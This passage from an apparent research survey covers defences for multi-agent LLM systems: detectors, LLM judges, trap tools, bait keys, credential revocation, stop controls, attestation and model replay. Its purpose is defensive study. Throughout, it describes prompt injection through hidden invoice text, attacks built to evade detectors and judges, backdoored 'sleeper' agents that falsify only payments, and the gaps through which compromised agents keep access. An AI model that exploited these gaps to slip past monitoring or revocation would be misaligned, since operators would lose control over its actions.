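| G-Safeguard | 68.0% | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0% | 34.2% | 30.2% |

The last column shows one of three disguised attacks, the one on which both detectors did worse than no defence. The detectors may have removed honest messages and kept the attacker's. The disguise also weakened the attack, since the undefended group did better against it than against the obvious one. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) similarly criticises earlier detectors for relying on openly malicious cues, and instead monitors the internal states of the agents' models.

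Zhang and colleagues also tried blocking or discounting messages based on the model's uncertainty about the words it generates, which raised accuracy under the same disguised attack to 48.6%. But they designed their attacks to evade embeddings, so an attacker who tried to make the model sound certain might do better against this defence.

Both signals weakened as the agents talked. Without early blocking, the embedding score's ability to separate disguised attackers from honest agents fell from 0.60 to 0.50 over three rounds, and the uncertainty score's fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Honest agents had begun repeating the attacker's claims, which made the source harder to identify. The signals weakened faster in densely connected groups. If a system waits for a bad record to build up, the evidence against the attacker may weaken in the meantime.

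A defence that uses a language model as a judge gives attackers another target, because the judge has to read their text. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026), an untrained judge with a separate memory of the user's intentions stopped every attack in the original test. That score was misleading, because the judge rejected nearly everything and completed none of the ordinary tasks. Attacks aimed at the judge itself succeeded 12.5% of the time, those aimed at its memory 25%, and those aimed at both 37.5%.

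Traps did better in *AgentShield* (2026), a different system from the one compared with DynaTrust. It gives an agent fake tools that no honest task requires, so a call to one suggests a compromise. The developers wrote 48 attacks to evade detection, some of which assumed full knowledge of the defence, and tried each three times in three languages on every model. They report no evasions on commercial models and seven on open-source ones. The commercial result rests on few successful attacks, because GPT-5-mini refused them all and GPT-4o-mini carried out only 43. The system detected all 43, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Traps also catch only agents that call a fake tool, and a peer can send C a false account number without calling one.

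A compromised peer may also fail a test request like those intrusion detectors send one another. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) periodically give agents questions with known answers and use the results to set how much each agent influences the others. They model each agent's new belief as a weighted mixture of its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. In this model, a stubborn agent at the centre of a network can dominate even a very large group if the others give more weight to their neighbours' beliefs than to their own initial beliefs. A compromised orchestrator would often be at the centre, so reducing its influence early matters more than adding honest agents around it.

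Abedini and colleagues report that adjusting trust in this way also works against adaptive attackers. But their attackers defended a wrong answer throughout a discussion, and questions with known answers can reveal that kind of behaviour. A sleeper that answers general questions correctly and falsifies only payments would pass such a test. To catch it, the operator would have to include realistic test payments whose correct account numbers are already stored where the agent cannot change them.

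## Tests of how quickly withdrawn authority stops working

DynaTrust can cut a suspect agent's links to its peers, but the agent's credentials for outside tools keep working until someone withdraws them. Once a monitor has reported agent C and the operator has decided, by a rule such as VERA's, that C must lose its access to the supplier database, detection (*d*) is over. The rest of the exposure window consists of the spread of the notice (*s*) and cached decisions (*c*). Researchers have put limits on this remainder by proof, simulation and tests on running software. A proved limit holds only in a system that meets the proof's assumptions.

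### Four ways to end a credential

A revocation list names the credentials that an issuer has withdrawn before they expire. The database downloads the list at intervals and refuses any credential on it. If the issuer publishes the list hourly, a credential revoked just after one list goes out can work for almost another hour. The database could instead ask the issuer about C's credential at every call, which removes most of the delay but adds a network request each time. The other two methods need no list or query. The issuer can give out tokens that expire within minutes and withdraw C's authority by not renewing its token, or the database can accept C's credential only while the agent above C keeps vouching for it.

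| Method | What the database needs | What happens if a message gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation list | The latest list | C keeps its access |
| Online query | An answer from the issuer at each call | The database must choose between refusing and accepting |
| Short expiry | A clock | C loses its access when the token expires |
| Renewal from a live parent | A clock and the parent's public key | C loses its access when the parent's last message gets too old |

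Rivest (1998) argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that the party accepting a credential should decide how fresh the evidence behind it must be, because that party bears the risk of a wrong decision. In Rivest's example, an electronic badge checker at the door of a sensitive room may need proof of employment that is at most a day old, which the company's weekly list cannot provide. By the same reasoning, the supplier database might accept hour-old evidence when C reads a phone number but require evidence from the last ten seconds when C changes a bank account. Fresher evidence requires more messages, so a single lifetime set by the issuer will be too long for some operations or needlessly short for others.

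Rivest also preferred positive statements ("this certificate is good") to negative ones ("this certificate is revoked"), partly as a matter of style. The last column of the table shows a practical reason to prefer them. If a renewal is lost, C loses access it may need, but a lost revocation lets C keep access it should not have.

In Rivest's scheme, the issuer guarantees a certificate for an initial period, after which it is probably still good until it expires. Between the guarantee and expiry, an acceptor with little at stake can take the certificate, while a more careful acceptor can ask for a newer one. The guarantee would be dangerous if a thief could use the key while it lasted, so Rivest handles stolen keys separately. An independent bureau collects reports of compromised keys and issues a "certificate of health" confirming that it has received no such report about the key in question.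 The acceptor can also demand a recent health certificate.

Such a certificate depends on someone noticing the theft, so it can shorten *s* and *c* but not *d*. It also covers only the key, so the bureau would have nothing to report after a prompt injection.

### Heartbeats from a live parent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) works out the fourth method in detail. The parent, here agent B, divides time into short periods called epochs, for example of ten seconds. In each epoch, B signs the epoch's number to produce a message called a heartbeat. When C calls the database, it attaches B's latest heartbeat and signs the heartbeat together with a random challenge from the database. The database checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from C's own parent, and refuses the call if the heartbeat is too old. The database needs only B's public key and its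 own clock, so the check works even when it can't reach the issuer.

If the operator stops B, C can go on using B's last heartbeat for a limited time. Deochake proves that this time is at most

*W*max + Δ*h* + *ε*

where *W*max is the greatest age the database accepts, Δ*h* is the length of an epoch and *ε* is the largest error between the clocks. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and ten-second epochs, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock error. To see why, suppose B signs the heartbeat for epoch 0 and stops at once. The database accepts that heartbeat during epochs 0, 1, 2 and 3, which last 40 seconds. If B had stopped at the end of epoch 0, C would have had only about 30 seconds left.

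Times measured on a workstation came close to these limits, at 39.2 seconds against 40 and, with shorter epochs, 7.8 seconds against 8. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent was first refused at 8.16 seconds against a limit of 8, which Deochake counts as a pass. A test that tries the credential only at intervals can detect the refusal slightly late, which may explain the excess.

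Deochake also ran five workers on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and killed their orchestrator. With heartbeats, the workers made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds the test lasted. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. In a separate run, a worker received injected instructions to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the check blocked all ten attempts.

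The paper's headline figure, a window 90 times shorter, comes from dividing one hour by 40 seconds. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the window would be 7.5 times shorter. Heartbeats might offer no gain over an online query at every call while the network works, but they would have an advantage when it fails.

However, honest agents also lose access if heartbeats stop arriving, and a whole group can freeze after 40 seconds. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats at random, the checks wrongly refused only 0.15% of legitimate attempts, because an agent lost access only after missing several heartbeats in a row. Real network failures often last longer than these random losses and affect many agents at once.

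### When the compromised parent keeps sending heartbeats

Heartbeats have the same weakness as automatic token renewal. If an attacker has steered B with injected text, B keeps signing heartbeats and C's credential keeps working. Deochake states that the protocol does not detect misbehaviour and that total exposure is the detection time plus the window. In the earlier example, C makes 200 calls before anyone stops B, and it would make about seven more in the 40 seconds afterwards.

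Stopping B may not be enough if the attacker has copied its heartbeat key, because the attacker can then produce heartbeats indefinitely. The operator has to send every tool a notice to reject that key, which brings back the dependence on the network that heartbeats were meant to remove. Deochake defends against this by keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that signs messages without revealing the key. Since the heartbeat key and the children's keys both derive from the parent's identity key, the enclave has to protect the identity key too.

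An attacker who controls B's software might not need to copy anything. The heartbeat is a signature over an epoch number and doesn't show when B made it. If the enclave signs whatever B's software requests, the attacker could have it sign next month's epochs in advance and pass the results to C. The database would refuse each heartbeat until its epoch began, then accept it, even if B had stopped weeks before. Deochake allows parents to sign some heartbeats early for planned disconnections and advises keeping that period short. To withstand a compromised parent, the enclave would have to enforce the limit itself with a clock the attacker cannot change.

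In a long chain, the database has to check every level. Otherwise, if the operator stops A, a compromised B below it could preserve C's access by continuing to send heartbeats to C. The paper's verification procedure checks only the direct parent's heartbeat, although Deochake says elsewhere that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the chain. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit.

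An operator could also move the heartbeat from B to a monitor that examines B before each signature. C's access would then depend on what the monitor can detect about B's state, which is the task of attestation.

### Limits by number of calls

The harm an agent can do in 40 seconds depends on how fast it works. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) measures this by multiplying an agent's speed by the lifetime of its credential. In the minute after losing authority, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000.

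The paper's units are less clear. Its abstract gives a 60-second window and a speed of 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The 6,000 calls in the results come from 60 ticks at 100 operations each, which is 60 seconds only if a tick lasts one second. But Parakhin's example of converting ticks to real time uses a tick of 10 milliseconds. With 10-millisecond ticks, the agent makes 10,000 calls a second and its credential expires after 0.6 seconds. A credential that lasted 60 seconds would allow 600,000 calls at that speed.

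Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by the number of operations. After *n* calls, the agent has to get a new credential from the issuer, which refuses if it has revoked the agent's authority in the meantime. However fast the agent works, it can make at most *n* calls after the revocation. Parakhin gives a short proof of this and compares the method with three others in simulation:

| Method | Unauthorised calls by one fast agent | Unauthorised calls by ten slower payment agents, average |
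| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify agents immediately | 500 | 14.9 |
| Check with the issuer at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Expire after a fixed time | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Expire after a fixed number of calls | 50 | 32.3 |

The fast agent makes 100 calls per tick and has a count limit of 50. Its results follow almost entirely from the chosen settings. Parakhin reports that all four results match the predicted values exactly, but the prediction for checking at intervals uses a network delay of one tick, while the scenario sets it at five. With a delay of five ticks, the formula gives 2,800.

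The count limit's 120-fold advantage over the time limit also reflects how often each credential needs renewal. The fast agent renews the count-limited credential every 50 calls and the time-limited one every 6,000, so it renews the count-limited one 120 times as often. A time limit of half a tick would also have allowed 50 calls and required the same number of renewals. The count limit has a real advantage if the agent speeds up after it is compromised. At ten times the speed, the half-tick credential would allow 500 calls, while the count-limited one would still allow 50.

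The count limit did slightly worse than the time limit for the payment agents. These agents act about once every two ticks, so a 60-call limit can last 120 ticks. An attacker could also save the remaining calls for later. A credential with both limits, expiring at whichever comes first, would cover both fast and slow agents.

A third scenario shows a 184-fold advantage for counting. However, the simulation runs for only 300 ticks and the time-limited credential lasts 3,000, so counting is compared with a credential that never expires during the run.

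In Parakhin's published pseudocode, the agent counts its own remaining calls and asks for renewal when the count reaches zero, but a compromised agent could skip this. The tools would have to keep the count instead, and they would need a shared total if C can use one credential at several tools. The proved limit applies to each credential separately, so 20 subagents with 50 calls each could make 1,000 calls in total. Parakhin acknowledges that the number of calls does not measure the damage, because an attacker can use all 50 on the most harmful operations available.

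### Revocations that arrive but are not enforced

A system that relies on notices needs to know when a notice has done its work. In Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, the setting is a company whose tools sit behind gateways, programs that check each agent's authority before letting a call through. The issuer sends a revocation to receivers, and each receiver passes it to its own gateways. The process has six stages:

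| Stage | What has happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| 1 | The issuer's system has queued the notice |
| 2 | The receiver has acknowledged it |
| 3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| 4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and confirmed this |
| 5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

The paper proves that evidence from stages 0 to 3 cannot establish that the revocation worked. It compares two cases with identical records up to stage 3. In the first, every gateway gets the notice and refuses the agent. In the second, one gateway never gets the notice from its receiver and lets a call through. A monitor that uses only records from stages 0 to 3 must give the same answer in both cases, so if it reports success, it will be wrong in the second.

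A live test on 16 cloud servers reproduced the second case. Two receivers each served four gateways, and a network rule blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways still admitted all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total, and each of the 112 changed a real file or database record. Without the rule, no calls got through. The results were the same in each of 30 rounds and on a second set of 16 servers. The share of 112 in 225 reflects how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

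Liu, Yu and Zhang then let an agent running GPT-4.1 mini choose its own calls in ten tasks, each attempted twice per condition. They revoked its authority after its first tool call. When all gateways received the revocation notice, they refused all 31 later calls. When the notice got stuck at a receiver, the agent made 344 later calls, which caused 145 changes. The agent probably made fewer calls in the first condition because it gave up after being refused.

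Heartbeats would have prevented this failure, because the stranded gateways would have refused the agent's new calls once its last heartbeat became too old, without having to be notified. But a gateway can't stop work it has already let through.

### Work already in flight

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a counterexample in which an operator does everything that usually counts as stopping an agent, but the agent's work still takes effect. A remote worker acts for two independent authorities, such as a company's finance and purchasing departments. A task from finance places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and gets a successful response, revokes the token that started it, and confirms that the local process has exited. But the message is still in the queue, and the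 worker picks it up and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

Each of the operator's three observations is true but covers only part of the system. The cancellation response shows only that one service accepted the request. The revoked token no longer works, but the task may already have used it to obtain another credential or to prepare an operation that needs no further check. Shutting down the worker would stop the transaction but would be over-revocation, because purchasing may still use the worker.

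Zhu and Wang's protocol aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence, in which nothing started under the withdrawn authority can still cause a new protected action, while work under other authorities continues. The protocol first records a cut, after which nobody can issue new authority from finance's old grant. Every service that could carry out a protected action then installs a fence, a rule that rejects anything still relying on that grant. Work that purchasing has independently authorised may continue only if the system explicitly switches it to purchasing's authority and checks it again.

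Messages between services must be tracked separately, because one can still be in transit when the sender truthfully reports that it has nothing left to send and the recipient that it has received nothing. The protocol therefore gives each handoff a unique identifier and requires a record of whether the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it or it expired.

The result has three possible values. *Quiescent* means the evidence is complete and every path is closed. *Not quiescent* means the system has found an open path. *Indeterminate* means it has found none but lacks some of the evidence, perhaps because a provider did not answer. A missing answer never counts as a success, however long the system waits.

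Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier issues no false certificates under nine assumptions, including that the operator has a complete list of the services the work could have reached. They also prove that if a reachable service offers neither a full account of its pending work nor a fence, no observer of the remaining evidence can always reach a correct yes-or-no verdict. An agent that uses ordinary commercial services may therefore get *indeterminate* after most shutdowns. Even a valid certificate would not remove the false bank account that A had planted in C's memory, because it does not cover information an agent has already seen.

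In their tests, a worker process schedules an action, acknowledges a cancellation and then tries to carry out the action anyway. The action succeeded after a cancellation alone or a cut without a fence. The service rejected it after a cut with a fence, even after a restart and when the request came from a process that had started before the cut. The action was already scheduled in every case, so the comparison supports the case for fences well. All 17 tests, which also covered missing messages and conflicting evidence, gave the outcomes the researchers had specified. The tests ran locally with harmless records in place of real actions, so they show that the program follows its specification but not whether actual providers could supply the evidence.

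### Stop controls in existing frameworks

In software that developers already use, actions can easily take effect after they are cancelled. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. The test programs used small functions that recorded when an action took effect, with no language model involved. In every framework, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the caller received confirmation of the cancellation.

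Whether cancellation stopped a running tool often depended on how the tool was run, which operators rarely see. In three of the Python frameworks, cancellation stopped a tool written to run asynchronously, which regularly returns control to the framework, but the same tool ran to completion on a separate worker thread. *Airlock (2026)* describes a similar split in AutoGen, the predecessor of Microsoft's framework, and notes that an agent can try to cancel a task over the Agent2Agent protocol, "but success is not guaranteed".

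An operator who suspects C might leave it running and require human approval for its writes, but this can also let some actions through. In the five frameworks with approval before an action, Khan found that the pause held back only the branch waiting for an answer. If the agent had started another action in the same step, that action took effect during the pause, and rejecting the action awaiting approval could not undo it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 such actions went ahead, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did.

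How often this matters depends on whether models start several actions at once. In 215 of 1,200 live runs with real models, an action went ahead after its authority was withdrawn. This happened every time the model produced the relevant combination of calls, but Khan wrote the tasks to make that combination possible. On a more natural benchmark of customer service conversations, the models made changes one at a time and the failure did not occur. Injected text could reliably cause it, which matters more for a compromised agent.

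Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve each action before it can take effect. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per write. Like Zhu and Wang's fence, it works only if every action has to pass through it to reach a tool. Khan formally verified a model of SoundGate's core and compared the working program with that model in 12 million operations. This is a stronger check than testing alone, but it does not prove that the program itself is correct.

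### From a stolen bait to a revoked agent

All of these tests measure time from when someone decides to stop an agent. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) also measured part of the time before that decision, using bait credentials, which are fake keys placed where an attacker would look for a leaked one. Using one triggers automatic revocation, without a person having to review an alert.

In one run, five attacking agents and a legitimate one had access to a test service. Three attackers tried a fake key that the gateway had served as bait, and the gateway revoked each one's access on its first attempt, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the key. Most of that delay was the time the agents took to try the key. The gateway refused the three attackers' next 58 requests and did not change the other agents' access. In a single run of a separate cloud test, an attacker with a valid token logged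 in to a decoy service, and the gateway refused its next data request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login.

Two of the five attackers never triggered a revocation, and an agent that already has what it needs may have no reason to touch the bait. In an earlier experiment, a model found a real leaked key and ignored all the bait. A compromised C would be in a similar position because it already has a working database credential. Ghifiardi also found that removing the leak, without any bait, prevented data theft in all 20 trials. Adding bait prevented no further thefts, though it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 trials.

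In a different run, the bait also caught a legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. The models in these experiments were small, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, and a larger one might follow its instructions better. Still, traps depend on honest users leaving them alone, and a language model that treats any key it finds as useful won't do that.

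Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and keeping the response reversible. The gateway's revocations lasted 15 minutes, which limited the harm from a mistaken one. But a compromised agent would also regain access when the time ran out, with no check of whether anything about it had changed.

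## Attestation as a repeated check, and what it cannot see

Remote attestation can supply the check that Ghifiardi's gateway lacked before it restored an agent's access. The computer running the agent sends signed evidence about its software, and another party compares that evidence with what is expected. A heartbeat proves only that the parent is still running, while attestation can show that someone has replaced the parent's program. Attestation reveals much less when an agent has read hostile content but its software is intact.

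### How remote attestation works

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; RFC 9334), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as guidance. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier assesses the evidence, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide how far to trust the attester. In the supplier system, C and the server it runs on would be the attester, the database would be the relying party, and the company could run the verifier as a separate service.

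A check has four steps:

1. **Measurement.** A protected component on C's server computes a hash of C's software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. **Signature.** The component signs the hash with a key that C's software cannot read.
3. **Appraisal.** The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a reference value, such as the hash of the approved version.
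4. **Decision.** The database receives the result and applies its own policy. It might let any approved version read records but require the latest version for writes.

The component that measures has to be separate from the software it measures. If C measured itself, a compromised C could send the hash of its old, clean program. Computers often solve this by measuring in layers. Code in permanent memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system's core, and the core can measure C. A false measurement in a lower layer undermines everything above it. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the verifier has to take it on trust, usually because the manufacturer vouches for it.

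### Fresh signatures on old measurements

A compromised C could also send yesterday's evidence, from before the attack. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that evidence is recent:

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamp | The attester signs the time together with the evidence | It needs a trustworthy clock, and many protected environments have only an outside one |
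| Nonce | The checking party sends an unpredictable number, which the attester signs with the evidence | Each check needs its own number and an exchange of messages |
| Epoch identifier | A separate service regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and the attester includes the latest | Older evidence passes until the accepted period ends |

A nonce proves that the attester signed the evidence after receiving the number, but the measurement may be much older. Suppose C's server starts at 08:00 and measures C's program then. At 14:00 the database sends a nonce and gets back a fresh signature on a six-hour-old hash. If an attacker altered the running program at noon, the evidence would not show it. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that stored values are still correct when it signs them.

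A measurement can be out of date within seconds. Suppose the protected component measures C at 10:00:00, and the database receives the result two seconds later and relies on it for five minutes. If an attacker takes over C at 10:00:03, the database will still trust C for almost five minutes. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that this race condition is always possible. The relying party can only decide how old a result it will accept.

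How the result reaches the tool also matters. In the "passport model", C obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to each tool. In the "background-check model", the tool sends C's evidence to the verifier. A passport saves messages, but it is another cached decision, and tools may accept it until it expires even if C would now fail the check.

### Which parts of an agent have a correct value

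Appraisal needs a reference value, and only some parts of an agent have one. An operator can record approved hashes of the program, the model's weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the list of tools. The agent's context (the text currently in the model's input) changes at every step, and its memory may change with every task, so neither has an approved version to compare against.

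Suppose B reads an invoice containing hidden text that tells it to have C change a supplier's bank details, and B follows it.

| Part of B | When it normally changes | Hash after B reads the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program code | At a software update | Same |
| Model weights | When the operator changes the model | Same |
| System prompt | When a developer edits it | Same |
| Tools and permissions | When someone adds or changes a tool | Same |
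| Context | At every step | Different, as after any document |
| Memory | Whenever B stores a note | Different if B stores something, as after any note |

B's next attestation has a fresh nonce, a valid signature and four matching hashes. The verifier correctly approves it, because B is running the approved software. That software normally passes text to the model and acts on the model's output. Hashing the context as well wouldn't help, because an honest invoice also produces a hash that nobody has seen before. The verifier would have to judge what the text means, which detectors such as A-Trust attempt, with the errors described earlier.

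Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, bases a design on this division. Each agent has a certificate that names its model and contains a hash of its tools and their permissions. If an agent acquires a web browser while running, its current hash no longer matches the one in its certificate, and the system refuses it access until someone authorises the new set of tools. By design, new memories don't change the hash, because an agent would otherwise lose its access whenever it learned something. Zhou does not claim to block injection through a tool's output. Signed records of each interaction only help an investigator find where the hostile text entered.

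The measurable parts have gaps too. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only a public description, such as the tool's name, version and accepted inputs, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. Closed-source models have the same problem. In a variant designed to keep the tool list private, the agent itself recomputes the hash, so a compromised agent could submit its old list unless a separate component takes the measurement.

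These checks add little delay. Verifying a chain of certificates took about 97 microseconds, and the full system, including its records, added about 10 milliseconds to a task that five agents completed in a minute. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, whereas the access tokens in common use detected none of the attacks. But Zhou designed the attacks to break the properties the system checks, for example by using an unlisted tool. The tests therefore show that the checks work, but they don't measure what share of real attacks the system would catch.

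### Attesting the machine as well as the agent

Hashes are only as reliable as the machine that computes them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system meant to protect agents even from the company that owns the servers. Omega runs many agents inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor shields from that company, and runs the language model on a graphics processor with similar protection. After each task, Omega returns a signed report that combines hashes of the agent, the model, the policy, the user's input and the result.

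Bodea and colleagues measured how long each part of the attestation takes:

| Part | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| User's input and the result | About 0.2 seconds |

The whole process takes about 26 seconds, so Omega avoids repeating most of it. Each user attests the platform once, and the system stores the hashes of the model and agent for later reports. Each further task then needs only the last 0.2 seconds. But reusing a hash saves time because the system does not measure the model again. Measuring it every ten minutes would take 2.6% of the time, and measuring it every minute would take 26%.

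Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passes attestation will keep behaving as measured, and do not try to defend against its later compromise. Omega's memory store encrypts and numbers its entries so that the cloud provider cannot alter them or substitute an older copy. But if hostile text leads B to save a false account number, Omega protects that entry like any other.

Omega defends against injected instructions with a separate program that checks each agent's calls against a policy. For example, a rule can limit an agent to one purchase or require the user's approval for a transfer, regardless of what the model has read. The bank-details change would still go through if the policy allowed B to request it and C to make it.

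The researchers also proved formally that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. Their performance tests ran without the measured startup process and without the hardware privilege levels meant to isolate agents from the measuring component. They estimate that using those privilege levels would increase running time by at most 0.03%, but the tests provide little evidence of how well the isolation would hold.

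Omega's guarantees exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Researchers have published working attacks of both kinds on processors designed for confidential computing. An attacker who extracts the signing key can produce valid evidence for software that isn't running, and checking more often won't detect this. Verifiers have to stop accepting evidence from the affected hardware until its maker has fixed the flaw and replaced the keys.

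### Making access depend on the check

A failed check is useful only if it changes what the agent can do. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys in secure hardware controlled by a separate program. If the agent's environment fails a repeated attestation, the agent's credential becomes invalid. In the cloud, each credential lasts for one task, and the key service releases keys only to an environment whose measurements match the expected ones. An attacker who modifies the agent's software image therefore receives no keys for it.

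This closes part of the automatic-renewal loophole, because a signature alone is no longer enough to get a new credential. It does not stop the injected B, which still passes attestation and can misuse any service its permissions cover. For high-risk actions, Ganesan adds approval by a person on their own device. Each approval covers one exact action, so B cannot reuse it for another payment, but the person still has to notice that the account number is wrong.

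Ganesan also grades evidence from 0 to 3 according to how well the hardware protects the keys and the agent's code. A service could require a grade of 2 before an agent publishes software, without understanding each manufacturer's format. After a hardware break, the verifier could lower the grade of the affected machines, and services would restrict those machines under existing rules. The design has no full implementation yet, so nobody has measured how quickly a failed check would cut off an agent.

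### Running the model again

Many agents use a model through a provider's interface and cannot attest its weights. Zhou proposes replaying some of the agent's work instead. The checker gives the declared model the agent's recorded input and compares the model's output with the agent's. If someone has secretly swapped the model, the outputs should differ.

Checking a model by replaying its answers is harder than comparing hashes because language models often word an answer differently the second time, even with random sampling turned off. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and measured the share of characters that matched between repeated answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 98.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 16.9%, while answers from different models averaged 11.4%. The best single threshold for telling the same model from a different one was 14.6%. Kimi's average is barely above that,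 so a checker using this threshold would reject many of its honest replays.

Passing replays still limits how often a substitute model can misbehave. If it passes *n* randomly chosen prompts, then with 99% confidence it would fail on at most this share of similar prompts:

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

That is about 9% after 50 prompts and 2.3% after 200. The failure rate of a model altered to misbehave on one request in 10,000 is well below both limits, and 200 random prompts would have only a 2% chance of including such a request.

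Zhou also trained hidden triggers into three open models and detected the altered versions in at least 90% of attempts under every test setting. These cases were easy because the altered models' ordinary answers matched the originals by only 5.7% on average, less than the average for two different models. Zhou leaves open how well replay would detect a more carefully trained trigger.

Replay does not detect the injected invoice either. The recorded input contains the hidden text, so the declared model is likely to follow it again and produce a matching output. Replay will also reproduce the effect of a trigger that was already in the approved weights.

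Zhou proves a further limit for chains of agents. If nobody can verify agent B's output, replaying agent C shows only that C processed B's message correctly. The message may still have come from a substituted model, and the same doubt applies to every agent after C. Zhou therefore recommends putting models with repeatable answers in the middle of a chain and less repeatable ones at the end.

### How often to check

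A simple model shows how the interval between checks affects the time to detection. It is illustrative and does not describe any particular system. Suppose checks run every *T* minutes, a compromise begins at a random moment, and each check detects it with probability *d*, independently of the others. (This *d* is a probability, unlike the detection time in the formula for the exposure window.)

The first check comes after *T*/2 minutes on average. Detection takes 1/*d* checks on average, which adds 1/*d* − 1 further intervals:

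mean time to detection = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

With checks every ten minutes, this gives 5 minutes if every check succeeds, 15 if half do, and 195 if only one in 20 does. At C's rate of ten calls a minute, that is 50 calls in the first case and 1,950 in the last.

The best interval also depends on cost. Let each check cost *c*, let compromises occur at a low rate *r*, and let each one cause a loss *L* per minute until detection. The expected cost per minute is

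*c*/*T* + *rLT*(1/*d* − 1/2)

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(*c* / (*rL*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

Suppose a check costs one cent, the agent suffers one compromise a year, and each compromise costs $50 a minute. If every check detects an existing compromise, the best interval is about 14.5 minutes and detection takes about 7 minutes on average. If only one check in 20 does, the best interval falls to 2.3 minutes, but detection still takes about 45. An operator can only guess at *r* and *L*, but the best interval varies with the inverse square root of each, so it changes by a smaller factor than the error in the guess. If the true loss is four times the estimate, the best interval is half the calculated one.

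The most important assumption is that the checks are independent. Replay with new random prompts can come close to meeting it. Suppose a substituted model gives a detectably different answer on 5% of prompts. Replaying one prompt every ten minutes gives the 195-minute average. Replaying 50 prompts together every ten minutes raises *d* to 92% and cuts the average to 5.8 minutes. Spreading those 50 out, one every 12 seconds, cuts it to 3.9 minutes.

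Hash checks behave differently because comparing the same hash again produces the same result. If the hashes cover the parts that change in 5% of compromises, the verifier finds those compromises at the next check and never finds the other 95%. The 195-minute average would be misleading here, since most compromises would last until something else exposed them.

If the check cannot detect a compromise, *d* is zero and shortening the interval does not help. Attesting B every second instead of every ten minutes would require 600 times as many checks and leave the injected instructions in place. An operator may do better by restarting B with an empty context every hour. That would end an injection confined to B's context within an hour, even if nobody detected it. It would not remove a note from B's memory or stop B from reading the same invoice again.

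### Finding work accepted before discovery

By the time a check or a person exposes a compromised peer, other agents have already received its outputs. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes signed records for tracing them. The software that hosts the agent, which Liu and Yu assume is trustworthy, signs a hash of every output together with its time and a reference to the delegation behind it. The agent has no access to the signing key, so an injection cannot make it forge or omit a record. If a compromised agent releases a hostile message, the record will still be valid, and it will show which organisation's system released the message.

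An investigator also needs to know who delegated to whom. Suppose one company runs agent A, another runs agent B, and a thief steals the second company's signing key. In two of the three designs Liu and Yu compare, only the receiving company signs the delegation record. The thief could create a record that falsely names A as the source of B's instructions, and investigators might blame the wrong company. The third design requires both companies' signatures and rejects the forgery. It still fails if the thief has both keys, and the delegating company must be online whenever one of its agents passes work to the other company.

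Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks per condition with a real language model on one computer. A task averaged 771 milliseconds without records and 813 with the two-signature design. One of the simpler designs took 826 milliseconds despite doing less work, so differences this small probably reflect variation in the model's speed. A separate test on cloud servers gives a better idea of the added time. Creating the records took 3.7 milliseconds, and verifying them fully took 5.0.

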